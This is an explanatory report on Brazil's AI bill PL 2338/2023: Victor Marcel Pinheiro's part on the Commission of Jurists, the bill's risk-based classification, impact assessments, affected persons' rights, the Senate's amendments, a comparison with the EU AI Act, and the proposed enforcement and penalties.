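# Victor Marcel Pinheiro and the risk-based model of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

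## Pinheiro's part in the making of the bill

Victor Marcel Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer, academic and civil servant of the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's Congress. In 2022 he sat on the Commission of Jurists, a group of eighteen legal experts whom the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, had appointed to draft a law on artificial intelligence. Pacheco introduced their draft in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill). It would be Brazil's first general law on AI. The bill sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do, prohibits those that pose an excessive risk and attaches extra duties to high-risk ones. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024, and the bill has been with the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025.

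The draft was the work of the whole Commission. No known document shows which of its articles Pinheiro wrote, or whether he wrote any, so the evidence for his own views has to come from what he said in meetings and published under his name. Little of either has been found: a speech of a few minutes, his remarks as moderator of one panel, an article on another subject and a co-written book chapter.

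### Career and published work

At the Commission's first meeting, on 30 March 2022, Pinheiro described himself as a citizen, a public servant of the Senate, a lawyer and an academic (minutes in Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

His academic subject seems to be lawmaking rather than technology. *Análise de Impacto Legislativo* (Cunha Filho, Arruda and Villela, 2023), a special issue of a journal of the São Paulo state legislature, includes an article he wrote alone on legislative impact analysis in Brazil and the European Union. This means studying a law's likely effects before a parliament passes it, or its actual effects afterwards. *Processo legislativo, questões de ordem e precedentes* (Maia Neto, 2023), a master's dissertation on how the Senate interprets its own rules of procedure, lists "Professor Doutor Victor Marcel Pinheiro" among the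 examiners. The dissertation was for IDP, a teaching and research institute in Brasília, though a seat on one examining board does not show that he teaches there. Two items are thin evidence for a whole career, but both are consistent with work for a legislature.

Pinheiro's one known publication on AI regulation is a chapter on how the bill would be enforced, which he wrote with Fabrício da Mota Alves, another member of the Commission. It appeared later, in 2026, in *Inteligência artificial e desafios regulatórios* ("Artificial intelligence and regulatory challenges"), from the legal publisher Forense.

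Alves had raised that subject at the first meeting, when he asked the Commission to discuss the state's role in inspecting AI and in giving people reasons to comply. According to the stenographic record (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022), he returned to it a month later, at the hearing of 29 April. There he passed on a warning from the Lisbon law professor Domingos Farinho that if legislators left oversight open, the courts would step in and do it in the worst possible way. Pinheiro spoke about other things at both meetings.

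### Why the Senate set up a commission

Three AI bills were already before Congress in early 2022: PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. The Chamber of Deputies had passed PL 21/2020, promoted mainly by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and the Senate had to decide what to do with it. The law firm BMA noted at the time that some jurists and parts of civil society had criticised the Chamber for passing it too fast, without hearings or public consultation. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who chaired the Commission, told its first meeting that the Chamber had held some hearings and that his colleagues would try to use them. The criticism was therefore slightly overstated, though the Chamber may still have passed the bill too fast.

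The Commission had to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text to replace all three bills. Its role was advisory, so senators could change or ignore the text. Cueva is a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was the rapporteur, the member who steers the drafting and presents the result. The other members included Miriam Wimmer of the ANPD, the national data protection authority, and specialists in consumer, competition and data protection law.

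According to the minutes, Cueva cited as a model at the opening session the rules that the European Union was discussing, which were based on risk management and would identify in advance the activities dangerous enough to justify heavier regulation. This risk-based approach later shaped the bill.

The Commission had 120 days, which Cueva called very short. Its work plan set aside two of three phases for consultation, first through public hearings and written submissions and then through an international seminar. The hearings took four days. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 28 April gives the format as fifteen minutes for each guest, then half an hour of debate. The first day dealt with what AI is and why, when and how a state should regulate it. On 29 April the guests discussed economic and social effects, experience in particular sectors, and risk. The sessions of 12 and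 13 May covered rights and duties, transparency, civil liability (who pays when a system causes damage) and legal instruments that leave room for innovation.

On 18 May the Commission reviewed the four days and extended the deadline for written contributions to 10 June, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that meeting. It met again on 9 and 10 June. The Commission delivered its final report in December 2022, whereas 120 days from its first meeting would have ended in late July.

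### What Pinheiro said there

Cueva asked each member to speak for about three minutes at the opening meeting. Pinheiro mainly argued that the technical detail of AI should not hide the political character of the subject (*politicidade*). He credited the thought behind this to Ana Frazão, a fellow member, who had said that the members probably agreed about principles and ends but disagreed about how to reach them, so regulating AI meant managing a series of trade-offs. Pinheiro linked this to Mendes's comment on human autonomy, about how people choose their paths and how others influence them.

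He then gave two reasons why the task was hard. One was that there was no established international standard, either in binding law or in non-binding guidelines, only proposals under discussion. He thought this made it more important to look at Brazil's own experience with the Marco Civil da Internet (the country's basic internet law), the general data protection law (LGPD), and the constitution as the Supreme Court interprets it.

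The other reason was distrust. Pinheiro said surveys show that Brazilians have comparatively little confidence in state institutions, and the law would cover the use of AI by public bodies as well as by companies. This is the most distinctive point in the speech, since it does not follow from the European debate. Low trust in the state could justify either tight limits on public bodies' use of AI or giving a new public regulator little power, but Pinheiro argued for neither. He ended by asking for a wide debate with civil society, public authorities and the different sectors.

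Pinheiro did not mention grading AI by risk either. Wimmer had asked her colleagues to start from risks and benefits, and Estela Aranha, who spoke after Pinheiro, preferred regulating the changes AI causes in society rather than the technology itself. Pinheiro expressed neither position in his speech.

His second recorded contribution was on 29 April 2022, when he and Mariana Valente moderated the first panel of the day by video link. The panel covered the economic and social context of AI and its benefits, including consumption, research, databases and copyright. The guests represented technology manufacturers, online platforms, service companies, a copyright institute and the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo. Pinheiro introduced the panel by saying he expected it to show various benefits of the technology and some of its risks, in areas from health care and education to freedom of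 expression and democracy.

In his question after the talks, Pinheiro observed that practically every presentation the Commission had heard raised transparency, and with it the possibility of explaining to an affected person why a system had produced a particular decision or suggestion at a particular moment. An affected person is anyone subject to a system's decisions or outputs, whether or not they use the system themselves.

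He said Brazil already had some experience with this. The Cadastro Positivo law of 2011 governs registers of people's payment histories, which lenders use for credit scoring. He said that law and later STJ decisions had brought progress on profiling, the practice of sorting people into categories by how they consume and behave. People may want to know why a company put them in one category rather than another, so he asked Samanta Oliveira, of the platform association ABO2O, and Mariane Schettert, of a body representing service companies, what their sectors had learned from explaining scores and profiles under the 2011 law.

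Pinheiro did not get much of an answer, partly because each guest had only about three minutes left. Oliveira described how payment companies and banks send standardised information to the credit bureaus, which build their scoring models from it, but did not explain how a person finds out why their own score is low, which was closer to what Pinheiro had asked. Schettert did not discuss the credit law; she saw the difficulty as AI's inability to explain the reasoning behind its answers. Pinheiro thanked Oliveira and moved on to the next speaker, and Alves, presiding from the Senate, closed the panel.

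The question is still the best evidence of what interested Pinheiro personally. He treated explanation as something Brazilian law had already tried in one industry, and he wanted to know how it had gone. The Commission's draft later included a right to an explanation. No known evidence connects that clause to him in particular, and he said himself that nearly every speaker had raised the subject.

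Pinheiro may well have spoken at other sessions, but the material found so far from 2022 includes no statement by him on the risk categories, penalties or which body should supervise AI.

### From the draft to the Chamber of Deputies

The version that Pacheco introduced in May 2023 is the Original text. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) opens with an article that sets general national rules for developing, implementing and using AI responsibly. Its stated aims are to protect fundamental rights and to secure safe and reliable systems, for the benefit of people, democracy and development. Pacheco is the bill's formal author, and the Senate's records do not give the Commission's members that status.

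The Senate then created a temporary committee of its own members to examine the bills connected with the Commission's report. Like the Commission, it had 120 days and needed longer. Senator Eduardo Gomes chaired its eleventh meeting, on 26 October 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). The committee was still at work the following June, by which time Senator Carlos Viana was its chair and Gomes was rapporteur for the bill, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024). How the bill should define and assess risk was still an open question, and the committee devoted a whole hearing to it on 1 July 2024, as Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) shows.

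Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the party groups reached an agreement and the committee then approved the bill in a symbolic vote, in which individual votes are not counted. The full Senate passed it under an urgency procedure on 10 December 2024. This amended version, the Senate text, is the one that matters legally from this point on. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record of the bill's progress, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

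The Chamber formed a special committee with Deputy Luísa Canziani as chair and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), dated May 2025, set out hearings from June to September, followed by Ribeiro's report, a debate and a committee vote. The first topic was the definition of AI and the merits of different models of regulation. The Commission of Jurists had covered similar questions on its first day of hearings three years before. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied the committee's work from 20 May to 30 September 2025, looking at who took part in the hearings and which topics dominated.

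The next step took far longer. In early June 2026 Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). Within days the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Motta also set the condition that the Chamber first talk to the Senate, as Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. If the deputies change the Senate text, the bill returns to the Senate, which can reject their changes and send its own version to the president of the republic for signature. Deputies who want their amendments to survive therefore have to settle them with the senators beforehand.

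In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi noted that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law to follow, although the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign applied to them immediately. Argument over the bill's content continued. At an early August debate covered in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), experts and government representatives called for a law that protects journalism and copyright without holding back innovation.

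The bill's last confirmed status dates from 25 August 2026, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur. No news of a vote has surfaced since then, but the bill's exact position in December 2026 is unconfirmed. If the Chamber keeps to its plan, the special committee has to vote on Ribeiro's report before the full house takes up the bill.

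## The case for regulating AI by degree of risk

The Commission of Jurists argued for the bill's risk-based model in its final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). The Commission made this argument collectively, and Pinheiro's only known connection to it is his membership in the Commission.

The report contains an explanatory statement and the draft law. The Original text published by the Senado Federal follows the draft closely, so the draft's article numbers apply to both.

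### The Commission's argument

The Commission wanted to combine duties graded by risk with rights for the people an AI system affects. A program that decides who gets a job would be subject to more duties than a spam filter. According to the Commission, the weight of regulation should depend on the possible risks of the context in which the technology is used.

At the hearing of 29 April 2022, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, argued that risk has to follow from the specific purpose, according to the Senado Federal's record. He used an example from Fabro Steibel, who had spoken the day before. A self-driving machine that sows seed on a farm poses a very different risk from a self-driving car in the street, although the technology may be much the same. Camargo warned that too many duties on low-risk industrial uses could make them unviable.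 The draft is consistent with his point, though he may not have influenced it, because it treats autonomous vehicles as high-risk only where their use can endanger people physically.

Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recall in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that much of the private sector spent 2021 and 2022 asking for a law that set out principles but no risk rules. They think such a law would have been ineffective. They are not neutral, since they write for Data Privacy Brasil, which campaigned for the bill and whose co-director, Bruno Bioni, sat on the Commission.

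The Commission devoted a panel that afternoon to the grading of risk, unacceptable risks and the precautionary principle. The speakers were Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil, the lawyer Priscila Lauande Rodrigues, André Lucas Fernandes of the Recife institute IP.rec, and the professors João Paulo Cândia Veiga and Heloisa Estellita. At the international seminar in June, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum described risk as continuous and full of nuance, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião* (2022). Continuous risk fits awkwardly into fixed legal categories, a problem the draft partly addresses by letting a regulator update the list and making companies repeat their assessments.

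Risk grading is also done in advance and for whole classes of systems, so it cannot show whether a program treated a particular rejected applicant fairly. This is the best reason for adding individual rights. The Commission called the aim "informational due process", meaning that when an automated decision may affect a person's freedoms, that person should be able to learn the grounds for it and respond to them, much as in a court case.

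Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, gave the seminar another reason to start from rights. He said that simply weighing risks against benefits treats a system's efficiency as equal in importance to human rights, while starting from rights prevents an economic interest alone from prevailing. The draft is close to Mantelero's position but does not fully adopt it. It requires companies to record a high-risk system's benefits as well as its dangers, but prohibits unlawful discrimination by any system.

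The Commission also assumed that Brazil does not have to choose between protecting rights and developing its economy, because predictable rules give companies legal certainty. This is the weakest step in the argument, since the explanatory statement asserts it without demonstrating it, and compliance has costs. Pinheiro was more open about the trade-offs, which he had raised at the first meeting. The two positions are compatible, because the Commission denied only that Brazil must give up one goal entirely to pursue the other.

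The Commission also wrote that the law should not copy foreign rules, because structural inequality, above all racism, shapes how technology affects Brazilians. The draft therefore treats harm to vulnerable groups as a reason to classify a system as high-risk. It also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group.

### How a system gets its category

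Suppose a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The draft calls the firm the provider and the chain the operator.

The firm must carry out a preliminary assessment before the program goes on sale or into service (Article 13). If it concludes that the program is not high-risk, it must keep a record so that others can later hold it to account. The supervising authority can reclassify the program after giving notice, and can order an algorithmic impact assessment while it investigates. A fraudulent, incomplete or untrue preliminary assessment can bring penalties.

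These safeguards matter because the company has an interest in a low risk classification. Eike Gräf, a European Commission official, told the June seminar that under the EU proposal the legislator defines what is risky so that companies cannot avoid the rules by classifying their own systems. Under Brazil's draft, the company classifies its own system, but against a list in the law.

The firm first has to rule out excessive risk. Article 14 prohibits three things:

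- subliminal techniques that aim to make people behave in ways dangerous to their health or safety, or have that effect;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end;
- universal scores with which public authorities rank people by social behaviour or personality, where these decide access to goods, services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

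The CV program does none of this. The qualifier in the last item leaves public authorities some room to argue that a particular score is proportionate.

Article 15 restricts remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces on camera. For public security, it allows continuous identification in publicly accessible spaces only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual criminal case. Even then, the police may use it only when prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, looking for victims or missing people, or catching someone in the act. The federal law must also require an official to review each match before anyone acts on it. The Commission said it had received many contributions on the dangers of this technology.

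The high-risk list in Article 17 has fourteen entries, including critical infrastructure, education, essential services, credit scoring, emergency calls, the courts, health care, biometric identification, policing and border control. It also covers screening, filtering and evaluating job candidates, as BMA also noted of the original text, so a firm that uses AI for these tasks can hardly avoid the high-risk label.

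The authority can add new uses to both the prohibited and the high-risk lists (Article 18). It needs at least one of nine grounds, among them large scale, effects on a vulnerable group, harm that is hard to reverse, earlier damage from a similar system, and low transparency. Another ground is that the system could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service, which would cover a great deal. The main restraint is procedural, since the authority must first consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and hearings, and study the likely effects of the change.

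### Duties and the impact assessment

Article 19 sets some governance duties for every system, whatever its risk. The firm and the supermarket must tell people they are dealing with AI, manage data to prevent discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law and keep the system secure. These duties last from the first design until the system is retired.

A high-risk classification adds many more duties (Article 20). The two companies must document how the program works and how its makers designed it, log its operation automatically, and test its accuracy and robustness. They must also check the training data for gaps and distortions. For instance, if the firm trained the program on the chain's past hiring decisions, it would have to check those decisions for prejudice. The people who supervise the program must understand its limits, know that humans tend to trust automated results too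 much, and be able to ignore or reverse a ranking or stop the program.

Article 21 places further duties on public bodies that it does not place on the supermarket. A city government that wanted the same program would have to consult the public beforehand and publish its preliminary assessment. The city would also have to stop using the program if the impact assessment showed risks that the city could not eliminate or substantially reduce.

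The draft requires providers and operators to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment whenever the preliminary assessment finds high risk (Article 22). They must send both assessments to the authority. The assessors must have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and be functionally independent, and the authority can decide when they must come from outside the provider (Article 23).

Article 24 sets four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. For the CV program, the assessors would record:

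- the known and foreseeable risks, such as ranking women or Black applicants lower, and the expected benefits;
- how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach and how serious it would be;
- the program's logic and the results of tests, especially for discrimination;
- the measures against each risk, and the risk that remains afterwards.

Where harm could be irreversible, they must also consider early, incomplete or even speculative evidence, a fairly strong form of the precautionary principle. If a new danger appears after launch, the companies must immediately tell the authority and the people affected.

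The assessment continues throughout the system's life, with periodic updates and some public consultation (Article 25). Its conclusions are public, except for trade secrets, and must include at least the system's purpose and context, the measures taken, the remaining risk and any participation by affected groups (Article 26). The authority would collect these documents in a public database (Article 43). A rejected applicant, a journalist or a union could then look up what the firm had found, though not necessarily the full tests.

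### The rights of affected persons

In the draft, rights depend on how a decision affects a person, and only indirectly on the system's risk category. Applicants have a right to know in advance that a program will rank them, what it does, who operates it and what part humans play (Article 7). Anyone the program affects can ask for an explanation of the result, including the criteria, the data and, where appropriate, how much each criterion counted (Article 8). The company must answer free of charge within fifteen days, a deadline it can extend once.

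The rights to contest a result and to request human review apply only if the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests (Articles 9 and 10). Losing a chance at a job should meet that test. An applicant could argue, for example, that the program relied on outdated data or on a statistically unreliable method. The company can refuse human review only if it proves that such review is impossible, and it must then find another effective way to reconsider the decision.

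According to Zanatta and Rielli's analysis, the Senate changed this arrangement. They describe the version the Senate's committee approved on 5 December 2024, five days before the full Senate voted, so details of the final Senate text may differ.

| Right | Original text | Senate text (committee version) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the use of AI | All systems | All systems |
| Privacy and non-discrimination | All systems | All systems |
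| Explanation | All systems, on request | High-risk systems only |
| Contestation | Decisions with relevant legal effects or significant impact | High-risk systems only |
| Human review | Decisions with relevant legal effects or significant impact | High-risk systems only |

The applicant in the example keeps every right because recruitment is still high-risk. People harmed by an unlisted system are worse off. The original text let them rely on the system's effect on their own lives, but the Senate text first requires the system to belong to a qualifying category. The Senate text also replaces the fifteen-day limit with a "reasonable" period and leaves the details to regulators.

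### What else the Senate changed

The preliminary assessment seems to have become optional. Zanatta and Rielli write that companies "may" carry it out, and Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to make clearer that it is voluntary. The assessment is now in Article 12, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants the Chamber to make it compulsory. The change may matter little for the CV program, because the bill itself lists recruitment. It matters more for borderline systems, where a firm that never assesses its product leaves no record for a regulator to check.

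The committee version adds bans on autonomous weapons, systems that help produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict crime. The Commission had treated individual crime prediction only as high-risk.

The exceptions for remote biometric identification grew as well. Police could use it in real time to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants, which the Commission's draft did not expressly allow. This could be a large exception in practice, because a camera system has to compare everybody's face to find one wanted person in a crowd. In ordinary investigations, police would still need a judge's prior authorisation and reasonable evidence against the suspect, and could use the technology only if they had no other means of getting the proof. When they catch someone in the act of a crime that carries a sentence above two years,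 they would only have to notify a judge immediately.

The high-risk list shrank to twelve entries, and several became narrower. Systems in education, for example, count as high-risk only if they are decisive for admission or progress, or if they monitor students for purposes beyond safety. Credit scoring no longer has its own entry, although a lender's system might still fall under "essential" private services. If it does not, the bill's right to an explanation would not cover credit scoring, which Pinheiro asked about in April 2022, and people with low scores would have to rely on existing law.

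The algorithmic impact assessment is still compulsory for high-risk systems and its conclusions are still public, but companies can choose their own method as long as they include the minimum required content. Later regulation will set when they must share the assessment with a sector's authority, whereas the draft had required them to send it every time.

The Commission's draft, finished within a week of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, barely covers general-purpose models or generative ones, which produce text, images or code. Its only specific rule on them is that providers of general-purpose systems must include the intended applications in their preliminary assessment. A model that can screen CVs, write adverts and answer medical questions does not fit easily into a scheme that grades systems by purpose.

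The committee version defines both kinds of model, as well as the "systemic risk" they can pose to individual and social rights. It requires synthetic content to carry an identifier that helps people verify its origin. But at the last stage the bill lost a broader duty, which would have required developers of generative systems to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to rights, the environment and the integrity of information before a commercial launch. According to Senado Federal's report on the amendments, Amendment 153 had proposed deleting that duty and taking internet applications off the high-risk list. The committee version does not list them as high-risk, and it leaves content moderation and recommendation to separate legislation.

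The same amendment sought to drop risks to information integrity and democracy from the criteria for new high-risk uses. Brasil de Fato reported that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, made this change at the opposition's request. Regulators still kept the power to add high-risk uses. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) links such later reclassification under Articles 14 to 16 to the aim of a lasting, technology-neutral law.

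### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The Commission worked from the proposal for the EU AI Act, which became law only in 2024. The Brazilian and European systems are very similar, and both treat the CV program as high-risk. They differ more in what the supermarket would have to do and what an applicant could demand.

The EU bans social scoring by both companies and public authorities, whereas Brazil's ban covers only the public sector. The EU also prohibits most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, while the Brazilian Senate's committee put emotion recognition on the high-risk list. A video-interview tool that scores applicants' feelings would therefore be legal in Brazil, subject to strict duties, but probably illegal in the EU. Brazil's prohibitions go further on autonomous weapons, because the EU AI Act does not cover military uses.

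The EU treats an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already falls under safety laws, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment. A provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a program that evaluates individual applicants would normally stay high-risk.

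In this example, the EU Act and Brazil's bill probably differ most on impact assessments. In the EU, the software firm must check that its product meets the Act's requirements. Mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems must also assess effects on fundamental rights. An ordinary supermarket chain does not have to, though data protection law may require a different study. Brazil's bill would require an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system, including those in the private sector.

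The EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of significant decisions that rest on listed high-risk systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right to contest decisions that a machine takes alone and to obtain human intervention. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told the June 2022 seminar that European courts and data protection authorities had already applied the GDPR to automated job screening. She said Brazil's LGPD is weaker because it lets people request a review of a fully automated decision but does not prohibit such decisions in principle.

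Brazil's bill would therefore fill a bigger gap than the EU AI Act did. The Commission also meant its protections to cover partly automated decisions. If a recruiter at the supermarket makes the final choice from the program's ranking, the GDPR's rule may not apply, but the applicant could still contest the ranking under the Brazilian draft.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, duties for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment were to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Whether the later dates are now binding is unconfirmed.

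## Who would enforce the bill, and with what penalties

Pinheiro and Alves wrote a chapter of about fourteen pages, "Os mecanismos de enforcement no Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023" ("The enforcement mechanisms in Bill 2338/2023"), for *Inteligência artificial e desafios regulatórios*, edited by Bioni, Alves and colleagues (2026). All four editors were members of the Commission of Jurists. The digital library of Brazil's electoral court offers the book's preface and table of contents but not the chapter, so this report cannot describe its argument. The bill itself sets out how the mechanisms would work.

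### From one authority to several

The Commission proposed that the government choose a single competent authority as the central body for applying the law. The original text did not name this authority or require it to be independent of the government. The authority would write the detailed rules, inspect companies and punish them after a procedure in which they could defend themselves and appeal. It could also demand information from any public body that used AI. An affected person could petition the authority if an operator failed to resolve their complaint in time. Existing regulators would keep their powers and coordinate with the authority through a permanent forum.

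In April 2024 Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, proposed a hybrid model. Agencies such as Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, and the Central Bank would supervise AI in their own sectors, and a competent authority would coordinate them. The ANPD (2024) supported this model in May and argued that it was itself the most suitable coordinator. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others have since agreed, including CGI.br, the committee that steers the internet in Brazil and draws its members from several sectors. CGI.br has also offered to join the system.

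Senator Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, a supplement to his report dated 3 December 2024, sets out the resulting system article by article. The committee approved a slightly later version on 5 December. According to the Senate's record, the full Senate then adopted that version with one change of wording, in the article on the public database of high-risk systems. The 3 December draft is therefore a good guide to the Senate text on enforcement, though one passage about incidents is doubtful.

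The system, called the SIA, would consist of the ANPD, the sectoral regulators, a council for cooperation between regulators (CRIA) and a committee of experts and scientists (CECIA). The government would decide which bodies belong to the SIA. One senator wanted to add three representatives of business confederations, but Gomes refused because the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups.

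The ANPD would write general rules that bind the whole regulatory system, including rules on how companies carry out algorithmic impact assessments and report serious incidents. The ANPD could also audit high-risk systems, receive anonymous complaints and investigate jointly with other regulators. The original text would have let it rule on an affected person's petition against an operator, but the list of its powers no longer includes this.

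A sectoral regulator would write the specific rules for its own field, inspect companies there and punish violations. Where a field has no regulator, the ANPD would do all of this, a role the bill calls the residual regulator. Several senators proposed amendments to delete that role, and the stated reason for two of the amendments was that it concentrated too much power in one body. Gomes replied that the role only filled a gap.

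The ANPD would probably enforce the bill against the supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with a CV program, since Brazil has no agency for supermarkets. If a bank used the same program, either the ANPD or the Central Bank could reasonably claim the case, because the Central Bank supervises banks but screening CVs is not really a banking activity.

### When regulators disagree

The articles that divide these powers do not specify which regulator has final authority. They allow the ANPD to sign coordination agreements with other regulators and make it chair of the CRIA, which is meant to harmonise the regulators' work. Both arrangements depend largely on the regulators' willingness to cooperate.

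The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma examined this problem for Data Privacy Brasil, at Bioni's request, in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025). She approves of the network because AI can monitor a dam, read a clinical test or manage motorway traffic, and she thinks no single "super agency" could have the expertise or the budget to regulate all of these uses. Regulated companies could also capture a single agency more easily.

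Palma argues that the ANPD should coordinate the other regulators without having hierarchical authority over them. The ANPD would issue general rules, and sectoral regulators would issue specific ones. But a rule on how to test medical software for racial bias, for example, could be either. She also acknowledges that the bill sometimes departs from this division by giving both the ANPD and a sectoral regulator the same power, or by letting the ANPD act on matters that would normally belong to the sector's regulator.

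She therefore proposes three additions: a single agenda of planned AI rules, joint decisions by regulators, and formal ways to settle conflicts. Some of these would require amending the 2019 law on regulatory agencies as well as the bill. A shared agenda seems easiest to adopt, because it would reveal overlapping plans before anyone had to comply with two sets of rules.

The government has meanwhile proposed a different structure. Presidência da República's *Institui o Sistema Nacional para Desenvolvimento, Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026), apparently the bill numbered PL 6.237/2025, would put a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the SIA. The council's members would be the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries. The government may have proposed a separate bill because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws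 that create federal executive bodies.

This council would coordinate and supervise national AI policy, and ministers could outnumber the ANPD on it five to one. The Senate text has no such body above the ANPD. The council's power to influence individual investigations would depend partly on the regulation that sets it up.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under the original text, providers and operators would also have to report serious security incidents to the competent authority, within a reasonable deadline set by the authority. These incidents include risks to life and physical integrity, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority would check how serious the incident is and could order the company to reverse or limit the effects.

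Under the Senate text, incident reports go to the sectoral regulator, and the duty to report starts only after that regulator has set the deadline and the criteria for seriousness. This is a weakness, because a slow regulator would leave its whole sector with no duty to report even serious incidents. Neither version sets the deadline in days.

Gomes's December draft also required companies to report serious violations of information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process. Senator Marcos Rogério had proposed removing this requirement, along with the one to report violations of fundamental rights, because he thought the terms were too open to interpretation. Gomes refused on 3 December. Two days later, Brasil de Fato reported last-minute cuts, and it is unconfirmed whether the passage survived them.

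### Penalties and the ceiling on fines

The two versions have the same six penalties:

- a warning;
- a fine;
- publication of the offence, once the authorities have confirmed it;
- exclusion for up to five years from the bill's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing new products under supervision;
- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation, either temporary or permanent;
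- a ban on processing particular databases.

A regulator can combine these penalties. For excessive-risk systems, both versions require at least a fine, and the original text adds a suspension of the company's activities. If regulators have reason to fear harm that would be hard to repair, they can also act before a case ends, for example by imposing a fine to pressure a company to comply.

The maximum fine is R$50 million per offence or, for private companies, 2% of what the company, its group or its conglomerate earned in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. The Senate text specifies gross revenue, so a company cannot deduct its costs. A foreign developer's sales in other countries do not count, whereas the EU AI Act uses worldwide turnover.

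Suppose the supermarket chain's group had gross revenue of R$4 billion in Brazil last year, including R$500 million in taxes. The base is R$3.5 billion, and 2% of that is R$70 million. The wording leaves unclear whether the chain could be fined that much. Both versions limit the fine "in total" to R$50 million per offence before they mention the percentage, which suggests that no company can be fined more than that per offence. But the Senate text puts an "or" before the percentage, which could make it a separate ceiling and allow a fine of R$70 million.

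The first reading is more convincing because Brazil's data protection law uses the same two figures and clearly makes R$50 million the overall limit. The percentage would then matter only for groups with less than R$2.5 billion in revenue after tax. A software firm with R$60 million in such revenue, for instance, could pay at most R$1.2 million, and an order to stop selling its only product would probably hurt it far more.

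The chain's fine could be much lower than R$50 million. Regulators must weigh twelve criteria, including the seriousness of the offence, the harm, the company's good faith, its gains, its finances and any earlier offences. Cooperation, quick corrections and internal safeguards count in its favour. If the chain used the program without the compulsory impact assessment but stopped at once and helped the investigation, it should pay less than a company that hid the problem. The original text also requires the authority to publish in advance its method for calculating penalties.

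The preliminary assessment is now voluntary, but CGI.br points out that the Senate text treats it as good practice that can benefit a company when a regulator sets the penalty. Signing up to a code of good practice can also be evidence of good faith. These are fairly modest incentives for a company that does not expect an inspection.

Because the ceiling applies to each offence, the chain might face a second fine for failing to tell applicants about the program. It could also face penalties under the consumer code and the data protection law, which the bill leaves in force. Senator de Jesus proposed an amendment barring a second administrative penalty where an authority had already imposed a final one for the same act, but Gomes rejected it. Regulators must still take the earlier penalty into account, which should reduce the second one.

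High maximum fines may not achieve much on their own. Palma writes that offenders in Brazil are very unlikely to be caught and that the state collects only a tiny part of the fines it imposes. Federal agencies have therefore turned to settlements, in which a company invests in something of public benefit instead of paying a fine. The Senate text also allows settlements, which a sectoral regulator can make alone but the ANPD can make only together with the sectoral regulators. The bill does not explain how the ANPD would settle in fields where it is the only regulator.

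### Compensation through the courts

A fine does not compensate the rejected applicant, who would have to sue. The original text states that administrative penalties do not replace full compensation. It also allows people to defend their rights individually or collectively, so a group of applicants could sue together.

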